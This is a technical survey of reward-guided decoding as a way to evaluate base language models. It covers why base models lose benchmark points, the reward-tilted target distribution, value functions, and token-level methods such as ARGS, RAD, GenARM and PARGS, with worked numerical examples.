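# Reward-Guided Decoding for Evaluating Base Language Models

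## Why base models score badly on benchmarks, and what a reward model adds

Reward-guided decoding generates text from a language model without changing its weights. A second model, the reward model, scores candidate responses, and the scores influence which text the procedure keeps. The method has recently been used to evaluate base models, which are language models that have been pre-trained to continue text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Developers usually post-train a base model, changing its weights with example answers or reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely), until it answers questions and follows instructions. Most benchmarks are designed for post-trained models. A base model given the same questions often produces text that a grading program cannot use, so a score near zero is weak evidence about what the model learned in pre-training.

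### From a question to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and pre-training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next in the training text gets more of that probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these single predictions:

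$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

To generate text, a program repeatedly draws one token from the model's distribution and appends it to the text. It stops when it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a fixed token limit.

The evaluator can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Direct decoding, the baseline throughout this subject, means sampling one response without guidance, usually with only the question as the prompt.

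To score a model on a benchmark, the evaluator writes each question into a prompt and the model generates a response. A program then searches the response for an answer in a prescribed form, such as a line beginning "ANSWER:" or an expression inside a LaTeX box (answer extraction), and compares it with the key. A base model can lose the point at any of these steps.

### How base models lose points

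In ordinary text, a question is often followed by something other than an answer, such as the next question on an exam or another remark from the person asking on a forum. A model trained to continue text reproduces these patterns. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Asked what power of 4 equals 8, the Qwen model first extended the question with "Also, please provide the source of this problem" and then solved it correctly. On a geometry problem, it added a request for an incorrect answer, and the solution that followed was wrong. The Llama model opened one reply with "Thanks!" and ran on for 1,701 tokens. It repeated one chemistry question, responded to another with a textbook reference, and returned nothing for a physics question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023)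 had already listed repeated questions, invented questions and surplus context as typical of untuned models.

How often a base model continues the text instead of answering the question depends heavily on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. When the prompt was just the question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, probably because Qwen2.5's developers had included question-and-answer data from chat models in pre-training. Some "base models" therefore already behave partly like chatbots, and results from the Qwen family may not carry over to other models.

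Base models sometimes generate text without stopping or switch to an unrelated task. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes a pilot version of a 30-billion-parameter model that, given only a heading for a new example, wrote division word problems endlessly. Asked for a dinner recommendation, it switched to a multiple-choice exercise about whether a sentence makes sense and began solving it. The developers traced both problems to repetitive synthetic data in the training set, so better filtering would reduce at least some of these failures.

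Then there is the form of the answer. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems whose answers must appear in a box, Wang and colleagues report that only 3.2% of Llama-3-8B's directly decoded responses contained a box. Its accuracy was 1.6%, and where a scorer accepts only boxed answers, accuracy cannot exceed the share of responses with a box. Such a figure is close to silent about the model's mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B boxed an answer 75.2% of the time and was right 62.8% of the time, so about two thirds of its lost points went with responses that had no box. (The same paper's main results put its direct accuracy at 55.8%, which would make that share a little over half.)

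Strict extraction can lower scores even further. In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 200 reasoning tasks before fine-tuning it. The model scored 0 of 200 under the benchmark's usual marking, which looks for an answer line in 167 of the tasks. It scored 85% in a fresh run where another language model read and marked every response. This difference probably overstates the effect of extraction. The paper says a language model was already marking the other 33 tasks in the failed run, and those scored zero too, which a missing answer line cannot explain. Strozzi made a cleaner comparison with the post-trained Claude Haiku 4.5 by marking the same responses twice, and its score rose from 78.5% to 95.5% when a language model did the marking. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found the same problem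 in the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which usually gave a bare answer without the box that the prompt asked for. Post-trained models also lose points to format, although the problem especially affects base models.

Better answer extraction does not fix every failure. One question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, asks how many stereoisomers a certain chlorinated alcohol has, with the options A) 4, B) 32, C) 8 and D) 16. Under direct decoding, Llama-3-8B produced only five tokens, "E) 32". There is no option E, and Wang and colleagues treat the response as invalid. A lenient marker that ignored the letter and read the number would still mark it wrong, since 32 is option B and the correct answer is D. The molecule has two stereocentres and two double bonds, each of which can take two forms, so it has 2⁴ = 16 stereoisomers. Mistakenly counting a carbon that carries two identical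 ethyl groups as another stereocentre gives 32. The response is too short to tell whether the model made that mistake or guessed. Qwen3-8B-Base also got the question wrong, but it wrote 385 tokens of orderly step-by-step work, so its error was in the chemistry.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gives similar evidence on a larger scale. Its two base models answered every question but ranked last among the 17 models, because their answers seldom contained the analysis the questions called for. The prompts and length limits differed between base and post-trained models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a base model's low score can accurately reflect the quality of its answers.

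### Ability, decoding and the recorded score

These cases show why we need to distinguish between what a model's weights make possible, the outputs a given decoding procedure produces, and the score those outputs receive. Benchmarks report only the score, and people tend to read it as a measure of what the weights make possible.

A usable definition of a model's ability has to refer to how probable good responses are, or to how little help the model needs to give them. It isn't enough that a good response is possible, because the model gives every token some probability above zero, which makes every answer possible. On a question with four options, even blind guessing produces the right letter at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time. Elicitation is whatever an evaluator does to make a model show an ability it has, and the difficulty is doing this without supplying the ability.

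The choice of procedure can greatly change a base model's score. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math500 with greedy decoding and varied only the prompt. The model scored 0.0% with a template that set up a conversation with tagged reasoning, 50.6% with Qwen's own chat template, 61.6% with four worked examples, and 69.0% with the bare question. *No Second Run* reports a similar spread for its own model. The best-scoring protocol on a coding benchmark also changed during that model's training, so an evaluator cannot find the right prompt once and keep using it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its performance close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of the performance lost in direct decoding is lost in the first few words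 of the response.

Even when answers are extracted correctly, a benchmark asks each question in only one wording, and a model that succeeds with that wording may fail with another (*Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, 2026). Two models can also have the same average score when one answers a small set of questions reliably and the other answers a large set occasionally.

### Why evaluators want these scores

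Evaluators have several reasons to test a base model before post-training it, even though almost nobody uses a base model as a product.

Developers save many checkpoints (copies of the weights) during pre-training and have to decide which to build on and whether further training still helps. Familiar base-model benchmarks are an imperfect guide to these decisions. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the same models' performance on open-ended medical questions after instruction tuning. In *No Second Run*, the average base score stayed around 61 during a period of training in which the score after light fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 in one group of checkpoints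 and 0.44 in another, where 1 would mean the same order. The study used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning and did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so changes in the order of neighbouring checkpoints may be partly noise. There is better evidence that base scores levelled off while scores after fine-tuning rose steadily.

Researchers also want to know which abilities come from pre-training and which from later training. To find out, they have to test the base model, because a behaviour seen in a post-trained model may already have been present before post-training. For example, many had credited reinforcement learning for the self-correcting remarks ("wait", "let's check") in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but Liu and colleagues found such remarks in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from.

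Scores for base models can also reveal an ability early. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had base models repair real software by continuing a log of shell commands that an instruction-tuned model had started. One model fixed 10.15% of issues in a single attempt at the end of one pre-training stage and 27.30% at the end of the next. The later stage introduced both records of agents at work and longer contexts, so the jump can't be attributed to either one alone, but the developers could see it long before the product was finished.

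Post-training every checkpoint first would take a lot of compute. The light version in *No Second Run* used a mix of 6.3 billion tokens and had to run separately for each checkpoint. Qin and colleagues also object that fine-tuning changes the model under evaluation. A higher score afterwards may reflect the fine-tuning data, or how well that data suited one checkpoint. This makes the method unsuitable for measuring what pre-training alone produced, but a developer who only wants to know which checkpoint to post-train can reasonably measure performance after a little post-training.

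### How a reward model learns to score

Reward-guided decoding leaves the base model's weights unchanged and uses a separate reward model to score responses. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the common design as a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number. The reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a response $y^{+}$ that a judge preferred, and a response $y^{-}$ that the judge rejected. The judges may be people or, more cheaply, another language model.

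Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores $r$ into the probability that the judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

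$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, its predicted probability of being preferred is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would change nothing. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and a reward of 4 on one question need not mean the same as a reward of 4 on another. The loss also doesn't measure whether a response is correct. Where judges preferred a tidy wrong answer to a messy right one, training raises the score of the wrong answer.

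Most reward models of this type score a finished response as a whole; Wu calls them outcome reward models. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning. In the stereoisomer question, an outcome model would give the whole response one score, and might reward faulty reasoning that ends in the correct "D". A process model could mark down the line that miscounts the stereocentres as soon as it appears. Decoding can therefore use step scores while a response is still being generated, whereas an outcome model can, strictly, score only the finished response. Step scores take more work to obtain because a person or an automated method has to assess the steps.

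Wang and colleagues combine these parts in Energy-Based Decoding (EBD), which samples responses from a frozen base model, rewrites parts of them and uses a reward model to decide which versions to keep. They argue that poor results under direct decoding may come from the mismatch between continuing text and performing a task, and that steering the sampling can correct for this without changing the weights. Scores rose for all five base models in their main tests. The argument depends on good responses already being fairly probable under the base model, and on a reward model that can recognise them. The reward model is a second trained model with its own knowledge and preferences. If a base model answered multiple-choice chemistry questions at random and the reward model could pick out the right answers, the two together would score highly, but all of the chemistry knowledge would come from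 the reward model.

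## The target: the base model's distribution reweighted by reward

A decoder that pursued reward alone could drift so far from the base model that its score no longer described that model. Wang and colleagues therefore start from an objective that credits reward and charges for distance from the base model:

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[S(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

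The prompt $x$ is fixed, so $p(y)$ is short for $p(y\mid x)$, the base model's probability for a complete response $y$. $S(y)$ is the response's reward, and $q$ is any distribution over responses that a decoder might produce. The second term contains the KL divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The guidance strength β sets the size of the penalty for divergence. At β = 3, each unit of divergence offsets a third of a point of reward.

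### The solution

Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(q)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{\beta S(y)}}$$

The products $p(y)\,e^{\beta S(y)}$ do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution, the reward-tilted distribution π:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta S(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\beta S(y)}$$

In terms of π, the objective becomes

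$$J(q)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $q=\pi$, so $\pi$ is the unique optimum.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses the same identity to describe post-training. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty moves a model towards this distribution by changing its weights, while guided decoding uses computation on each prompt to sample from it. A perfect guided decoder would behave like an ideally fine-tuned model with the same reward and penalty, so leaving the weights unchanged does not by itself make the result a purer measurement of the base model.

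### Three possible responses

Suppose a base model responds to a question in one of three ways, and a reward model scores each response. The base model continues the text without answering with probability 0.90 (reward −1), gives a wrong answer with probability 0.08 (reward 1), and gives the right answer with probability 0.02 (reward 1.5).

At β = 1, the three products are 0.90·e⁻¹ = 0.331, 0.08·e¹ = 0.217 and 0.02·e¹·⁵ = 0.090. They sum to Z = 0.638, and dividing by Z gives the right answer a probability of 14.0%. At β = 3, the products are 0.045, 1.607 and 1.800, Z is 3.452, and the right answer's probability rises to 52.2%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a reward of 1 for both answers.

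| β | Continuation | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer if both answers earn 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 51.9% | 34.1% | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 46.5% | 52.2% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 20.0% |

At β = 0 the output is the base model's. As β grows, the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward.

If right and wrong answers earn equal rewards, guidance multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so there are four wrong answers for every right one at any β. Guidance can then only remove continuations that don't answer the question, and accuracy cannot exceed 20%, the share of answers that are right. Dai and Du describe the general case, where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure and very strong guidance yields the base model's own distribution conditional on success. If success means giving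 any answer at all, guidance recovers only the answer format.

Selecting the right answer takes a reward model that ranks it above the wrong one. With the original rewards, the odds of a right answer against a wrong one are ¼·e^(β/2), which reach even at about β = 2.8. Selection starts to matter well before overall accuracy reaches 20%. At β = 1, overall accuracy is only 14%, but 29% of the answers are right, up from 20% at β = 0. To separate the effect of selecting the right answer from the effect of producing more answers, an evaluator needs both the overall accuracy and the accuracy among responses that contain an answer. If the rewards for the two answers were swapped, overall accuracy would be 7.3% at β = 1 and 5.3% at β = 3, because stronger guidance would produce more answers but most of them would be wrong.

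The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to doubling β. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels against Z, so it does not matter that reward scores have no natural zero. Wang and colleagues standardise the rewards for each prompt, using the mean and standard deviation of four initial responses, and set β to 3.5 by default. If one response scores a standard deviation higher than another, this default multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 33. Four responses give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the strength of guidance on the raw scores varies from prompt to prompt and is greatest where the four happened to get similar scores.

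### Why nobody can compute Z, and two ways to read the formula

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and computing Z exactly requires the probability and reward of every one. Z is also the average of $e^{\beta S(y)}$ over responses drawn from the base model, so it can be estimated from a sample, but at high β a small sample often misses the rare responses that dominate the average. In the example at β = 3, right answers contribute 52% of Z but appear only once in 50 draws on average. A sample of ten contains no right answers 82% of the time, and in those cases the estimate averages about half the true value.

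Comparing two responses is easier, because Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi(y)}=\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\,e^{\beta\,(S(y')-S(y))}$$

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, and the exponentiated reward acts as the likelihood, which is the probability of "this response is good" given the response. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or less under this interpretation. Subtracting 1.5 from each reward in the example gives −2.5, −0.5 and 0, and at β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.08, 0.61 and 1.

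Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the target without knowing Z. It draws a response from the base model, keeps it with the probability just given, and otherwise draws again. In the example, it needs about 7 draws per response at β = 1 and about 26 at β = 3. At β = 3, the target also raises the right answer's probability by a factor of 26, from 2% to 52%. This match is expected because, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows, the number of draws needed grows with the largest such factor over all responses.

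The Bayesian analogy is loose, because a true likelihood would have its own scale and leave no β to tune. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on such settings. They also divide the reward by β, so a large β in their formulas means weak guidance. Their distinction between choosing a target and approximating it is more useful in practice. A disappointing guided score can come from a reward that does not reflect the task or from a sampler that never got close to the target, and these problems need different fixes.

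The other reading comes from physics, where states of low energy are the more probable ones. With the energy

$$E(y)=-\log p(y)-\beta S(y)$$

the target is proportional to $e^{-E(y)}$. At β = 3 the continuation has energy 3.11, the wrong answer −0.47 and the right answer −0.59. This adds nothing to the mathematics, but it explains the name Energy-Based Decoding and makes the two demands on a response visible as a sum. A response can have low energy because the base model finds it likely, because the reward is high, or both.

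### The exact next-token rule

A language model writes from left to right, so the target has to become a rule for choosing the next token. The target's probability for a partial response $y_{\le t}$ is the sum over all the ways to complete it:

$$\pi(y_{\le t})=\frac{p(y_{\le t})\,\psi(y_{\le t})}{Z},\qquad \psi(y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t}\sim p(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\beta S(y)}\big]$$

Here ψ is the average exponentiated reward of the completions that the base model would write. Dividing by the same expression for the text one token shorter removes Z and gives the rule:

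$$\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})=p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{\psi(y_{\le t})}{\psi(y_{<t})}$$

Each candidate token's target probability is proportional to its base probability times the expected exponentiated reward of its completions. The denominator is the same for all candidates and only makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that every response in the example opens with "Also" or "We". "Also" has probability 0.70 and always leads to a continuation. "We" has probability 0.30, of which 0.20 goes to continuations, 0.08 to wrong answers and 0.02 to right ones. At β = 3, ψ is 0.05 after "Also" and 11.4 after "We", so the rule raises the probability of "We" from 30% to 99%. Applying the rule again after "We" gives the right answer 52.7% of the time, so the overall probability of a right answer is 0.99 × 52.7% = 52.2%, as in the table.

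Scoring the text so far would miss this, because one word gives a reward model little information. If it scores "Also" and "We" alike, the first word keeps its base probabilities and 70% of responses are lost at that point. Accuracy would then be 16%, even with perfect guidance from the second word on. Early word choices probably matter for real models too, since *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that fixing two opening tokens can recover much of a base model's performance.

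The problem remains even with more text to score. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sampling for Quality* that weights built only from the rewards of the text so far do not, in general, match the full target's probabilities for partial responses. Adding a term that sums over all possible continuations makes the match exact. Outcome reward models may also score fragments badly, as *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) points out.

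Exact token-by-token guidance therefore needs a value function, which scores partial text by the rewards of its possible completions. ψ is one such function, and (1/β)·log ψ expresses it in units of reward. After "We", this is 0.81, between the average reward of the completions (−0.3) and the best (1.5). *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains a model to give partial text the score of its best completion. This score suits a search for the highest reward but is the wrong weight for sampling. If one completion in a million had a reward of 1.5 and the rest had −1, the exact factor at β = 3 would be 0.05, while the best-completion rule would give 90.

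Computing ψ exactly is as infeasible as computing Z, which is ψ before the first token. Practical methods learn an approximation or estimate it from sampled completions. Doing so can save a great deal of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues note that even if the target at most doubles the probability of any single token, it can raise the probability of a whole response by a factor of 2 to the power of its length. For 50 tokens, rejection sampling could then take about 10¹⁵ draws, whereas with an exact value function the work grows roughly in proportion to the length.

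### Responses the base model almost never gives

Tilting multiplies probabilities, so it needs something to multiply. *DreOPD* (2026) proves that with bounded rewards the tilted distribution gives positive probability to exactly the same outputs as the original. For language models this is a weak guarantee, since they give almost every string some probability. The size of the multiplier says more. With rewards between −1 and 1.5 and β = 3, no response can gain by more than a factor of e⁷·⁵, about 1,800. If all the right answers together had a base probability of one in a million, guidance could not lift them above 0.18%. (It is the total that counts, because any particular long answer is rare.)

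A larger β raises this ceiling in theory, but the decoder still has to find a right answer, which would take a million independent draws on average. Faria and Smith (2025) likewise note in *Sample, Don't Search* that reweighting independent samples gives a worse approximation when the base model seldom produces high-reward responses. A value function estimated from the base model's own completions usually wouldn't help, because those completions would contain no right answer to learn from. A low guided score therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, since right answers may be too rare for the decoder to find.

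### Sampling from the target or maximising the reward

In the three-response example, a decoder that maximised reward would always return the right answer, while sampling at β = 3 returns it 52% of the time. But the maximiser does not use $p$. With unlimited search and the same reward model, it would return the same response for every base model, so its score would measure only the reward model. It would also return any string that the reward model overrated enough to rank first, however unlikely that string was under $p$.

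Korbak and colleagues also object that, even with a perfect reward, pure maximisation puts all the probability on the top-scoring response and discards the variety and uncertainty in the base model's distribution. The KL term prevents this at moderate β. At β = 3, always giving the right answer scores 0.20 on the objective, while the tilted mixture scores 0.41. The KL term becomes less effective at preventing this as β grows. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with weak regularisation the target itself tends to concentrate, so a lack of variety doesn't necessarily mean the sampler failed.

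Under the target at β = 2, the wrong answer has probability 53% and the right one 36%. A decoder that returns the single most probable response would therefore always be wrong, while a sampler would be right about a third of the time.

Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it moves towards pure maximisation as N increases. In the example, it is right whenever one of its draws is right, which happens 8% of the time with 4 draws, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. Faria and Smith contrast this with sampling from a fixed target, where extra computation only improves the approximation. At β = 3, a sampler's accuracy would approach 52% with more computation.

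## Guiding the choice of each token

The exact next-token rule multiplies each candidate's probability by ψ, which nobody can compute. Token-level methods replace ψ with a score from a trained model. They differ mainly in what that model learned to predict and how often it has to run. Nearly all of this research aims to make responses more helpful, less harmful or less toxic rather than to measure what a model can do, so its results are only indirectly relevant to evaluating base models.

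### One decoding step

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) illustrates a single step with the unfinished sentence "Hacking a bank account". The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the program keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, here "requires", "is" and "can". It appends each token separately to the sentence and runs the reward model on the result. It then multiplies each reward by the guidance strength (β = 2 in this example) and adds the product to the token's raw score.

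| Candidate | Raw score | Reward | Raw score + 2 × reward | Probability without guidance | Probability with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| requires | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 37.4% | 22.5% |
| is | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.19 | 33.2% | 50.0% |
| can | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.59 | 29.4% | 27.5% |

To get the probabilities, the program exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. (A raw score differs from a log-probability only by a constant that all tokens share, and the division removes it.) The program can draw a token using the probabilities in the last column or always take the most probable one, and then it repeats the procedure for the next token. In the illustration, the unguided sentence starts to explain what the hacking requires, while the guided one calls it illegal and unethical.

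In symbols, the rule is

$$q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,e^{\beta s(y_{\le t})}\qquad\text{for }y_t\text{ among the top }k$$

where $s(y_{\le t})$ is the score of the response so far, including the candidate token. If $s$ were (1/β)·log ψ and k covered the whole vocabulary, this would be the exact rule.

The limit on k matters especially for base models. A token outside the top k cannot be selected, however high its reward. If k is 10 and a base model ranks the natural first word of an answer eleventh, guided decoding cannot choose that word at any guidance strength.

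### What the score predicts

In the earliest of these methods, the score is a prediction of a label. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on texts with labels between 0 and 1 for a property such as toxicity. They wanted usable scores for unfinished text, so their loss compares the label $\hat r$ with the model's prediction $r_t$ after every token of a text of length $l$:

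$$L=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l}t\,(r_t-\hat r)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{l}t}$$

The factor $t$ gives later predictions more weight. In a four-token text, an error after the last token counts four times as much as the same error after the first. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so the model learns to predict roughly the average label of the training texts that begin with the same tokens.

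Those training texts may continue quite differently from what the guided model would write. Mudgal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, avoid this mismatch by sampling responses from the guided model itself. They score each finished response with an ordinary reward model and train a "prefix scorer" to predict that score from the partial response. The prefix scorer is a value function in the sense introduced above. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* points out, however, that every new base model needs fresh samples and a newly trained scorer. An evaluator comparing twenty checkpoints would have to train twenty scorers.

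Even a perfect prefix scorer of this kind would not reproduce the exact rule, because it learns the average reward, while ψ averages the exponentiated reward. In the three-response example at β = 3, guidance by average rewards would raise the probability of "We" from 30% to 78%, compared with 99% under the exact rule. The right answer would appear 41% of the time, compared with 52% under the exact rule and 16% if the first word were left unguided. The average undervalues openings that usually lead to poor responses but sometimes lead to a very good one, and many of a base model's openings may be like this.

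ARGS, by Khanov and colleagues, requires no special training. It scores the text so far with a reward model trained on finished responses, so it can use any existing reward model.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, instead build the reward out of token scores from the start. Their reward model is a second language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the log-probability that this model gives it:

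$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of finished responses, so it raises the sum for the preferred response relative to the sum for the rejected one. At decoding time, each term of the sum serves as the reward for one token:

$$q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\beta}$$

At β = 1, the setting in the main comparison, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalising. If the guided model assigns two tokens 60% and 40%, and the reward model assigns them 20% and 80%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which renormalise to guided probabilities of 27% and 73%.

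Xu and colleagues prove that requiring a reward to be a log-probability does not restrict which target distributions it can express. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the target unchanged, and the right constant makes the exponentiated rewards sum to one. However, the theorem concerns distributions over finished responses. The decoder renormalises at every token instead of once at the end, so it does not in general sample from the distribution that the theorem describes. For this reason, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues regard token-level guidance in general as a heuristic in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

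### Reward models and unfinished text

ARGS depends on a reward model giving sensible scores to partial responses, which it never saw in training. *A Critical Look* proves that training does not guarantee this. If the reward of a finished response is written as a sum of contributions from its tokens, training on finished responses constrains the total but not how it divides among the tokens. Suppose a three-token response should have a reward of 3. The contributions could be 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 5, −4 and 2, and the loss would be the same. The score of a partial response is the running total, so it can take any value. If the contributions are 0, 0 and 3, the base model alone chooses the first two tokens, and the reward has no influence until the last.

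The proof shows that training permits arbitrary scores for fragments, but real reward models may not give them. They process fragments with the same weights as whole responses, so they may well generalise sensibly. To check, the paper took 40 pairs of summaries, left a quarter of them whole and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. A reward model trained on full responses agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. The test is tiny, with at most ten pairs at each length, and people may themselves be poor judges of half a summary. Some further evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who observed that ARGS often degenerated into gibberish as its responses grew longer.

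The remedy in *A Critical Look* is to train on partial responses. If a judge preferred response $y^{+}$ to response $y^{-}$, then the first $i$ tokens of $y^{+}$ count as preferred to the first $i$ tokens of $y^{-}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}_{\le i})-r(x,y^{-}_{\le i})\big)$$

Many of these labels are wrong, since a response that ends badly may have begun well, but the errors average out over enough data. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two partial scores gives the probability that the first fragment belongs to the preferred response. That probability describes the responses in the preference data, not the continuations that the guided model would write. A reward model trained on the output of chat assistants may be unreliable for scoring a base model's response that begins with "Also, please provide the source".

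The method, which the paper names PARGS, uses these scores in the same token rule as ARGS. The result has a curious relationship to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to post-train a model on preferences. For each length $i$, there is an ideal RLHF policy that tilts the distribution of the first $i$ tokens:

$$\pi_i(y_{\le i})=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,p(y_{\le i})\,e^{\beta r(y_{\le i})}$$

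Dividing the policy for length $i$ by the policy for length $i-1$ gives

$$\frac{\pi_i(y_{\le i})}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{<i})}=\frac{Z_{i-1}}{Z_i}\,p(y_i\mid y_{<i})\,e^{\beta\,(r(y_{\le i})-r(y_{<i}))}$$

When the decoder chooses token $i$, the earlier text is fixed, so $r(y_{<i})$ and the two constants are the same for every candidate. Dropping these terms leaves an expression proportional to $p(y_i\mid y_{<i})\,e^{\beta r(y_{\le i})}$, which is the decoding rule. PARGS therefore samples from a ratio of two RLHF policies.

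Summing $\pi_i$ over its last token generally doesn't give $\pi_{i-1}$, so the two policies assign different probabilities to the text they share, and the successive steps don't combine into a single tilted distribution over responses. They would if each fragment's exponentiated score, $e^{\beta r}$, equalled the average exponentiated score of its one-token extensions under the base model. ψ has this property by definition, but preference training doesn't enforce it. The paper accepts the inconsistency in exchange for a rule that takes time proportional to the length of the response.

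*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* does constrain how scores at neighbouring lengths relate. It learns best-completion scores by training the score of each partial response to match the highest score among its one-token extensions. In the three-response example, guidance with these scores at β = 3 would raise the probability of "We" to 99.9%, slightly above the exact 99%.

### Cost per token

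At each step, most of these methods run the language model once and the reward model k times, once for each candidate. The extra computation depends on k and on the relative sizes of the two models. Deng and Raffel estimate that GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion operations per token. Running a GPT-2 Small reward model on 20 candidates adds 3.40 billion, so decoding takes 3.4 times as much computation as it would without guidance. LLaMA-65B needs 128.85 billion operations per token, so the same reward model adds only 3%.

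These figures assume that the reward model can reuse its computation from earlier tokens. RAD's reward model can, because it reads only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change its internal results for the earlier text. A model that reads in both directions must reprocess the whole text for every candidate. PARGS used such a model, DeBERTa, in its summarisation and dialogue experiments, but its cost estimate counts only one token's worth of work per candidate, so the true overhead is probably higher.

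| Method | Reward-model passes per token | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAD | 20 | 3.4× the operations of unguided decoding for GPT-2 Large; 1.03× for LLaMA-65B |
| ARGS | 10 | 1.9× the generation time of greedy decoding for OPT-2.7B |
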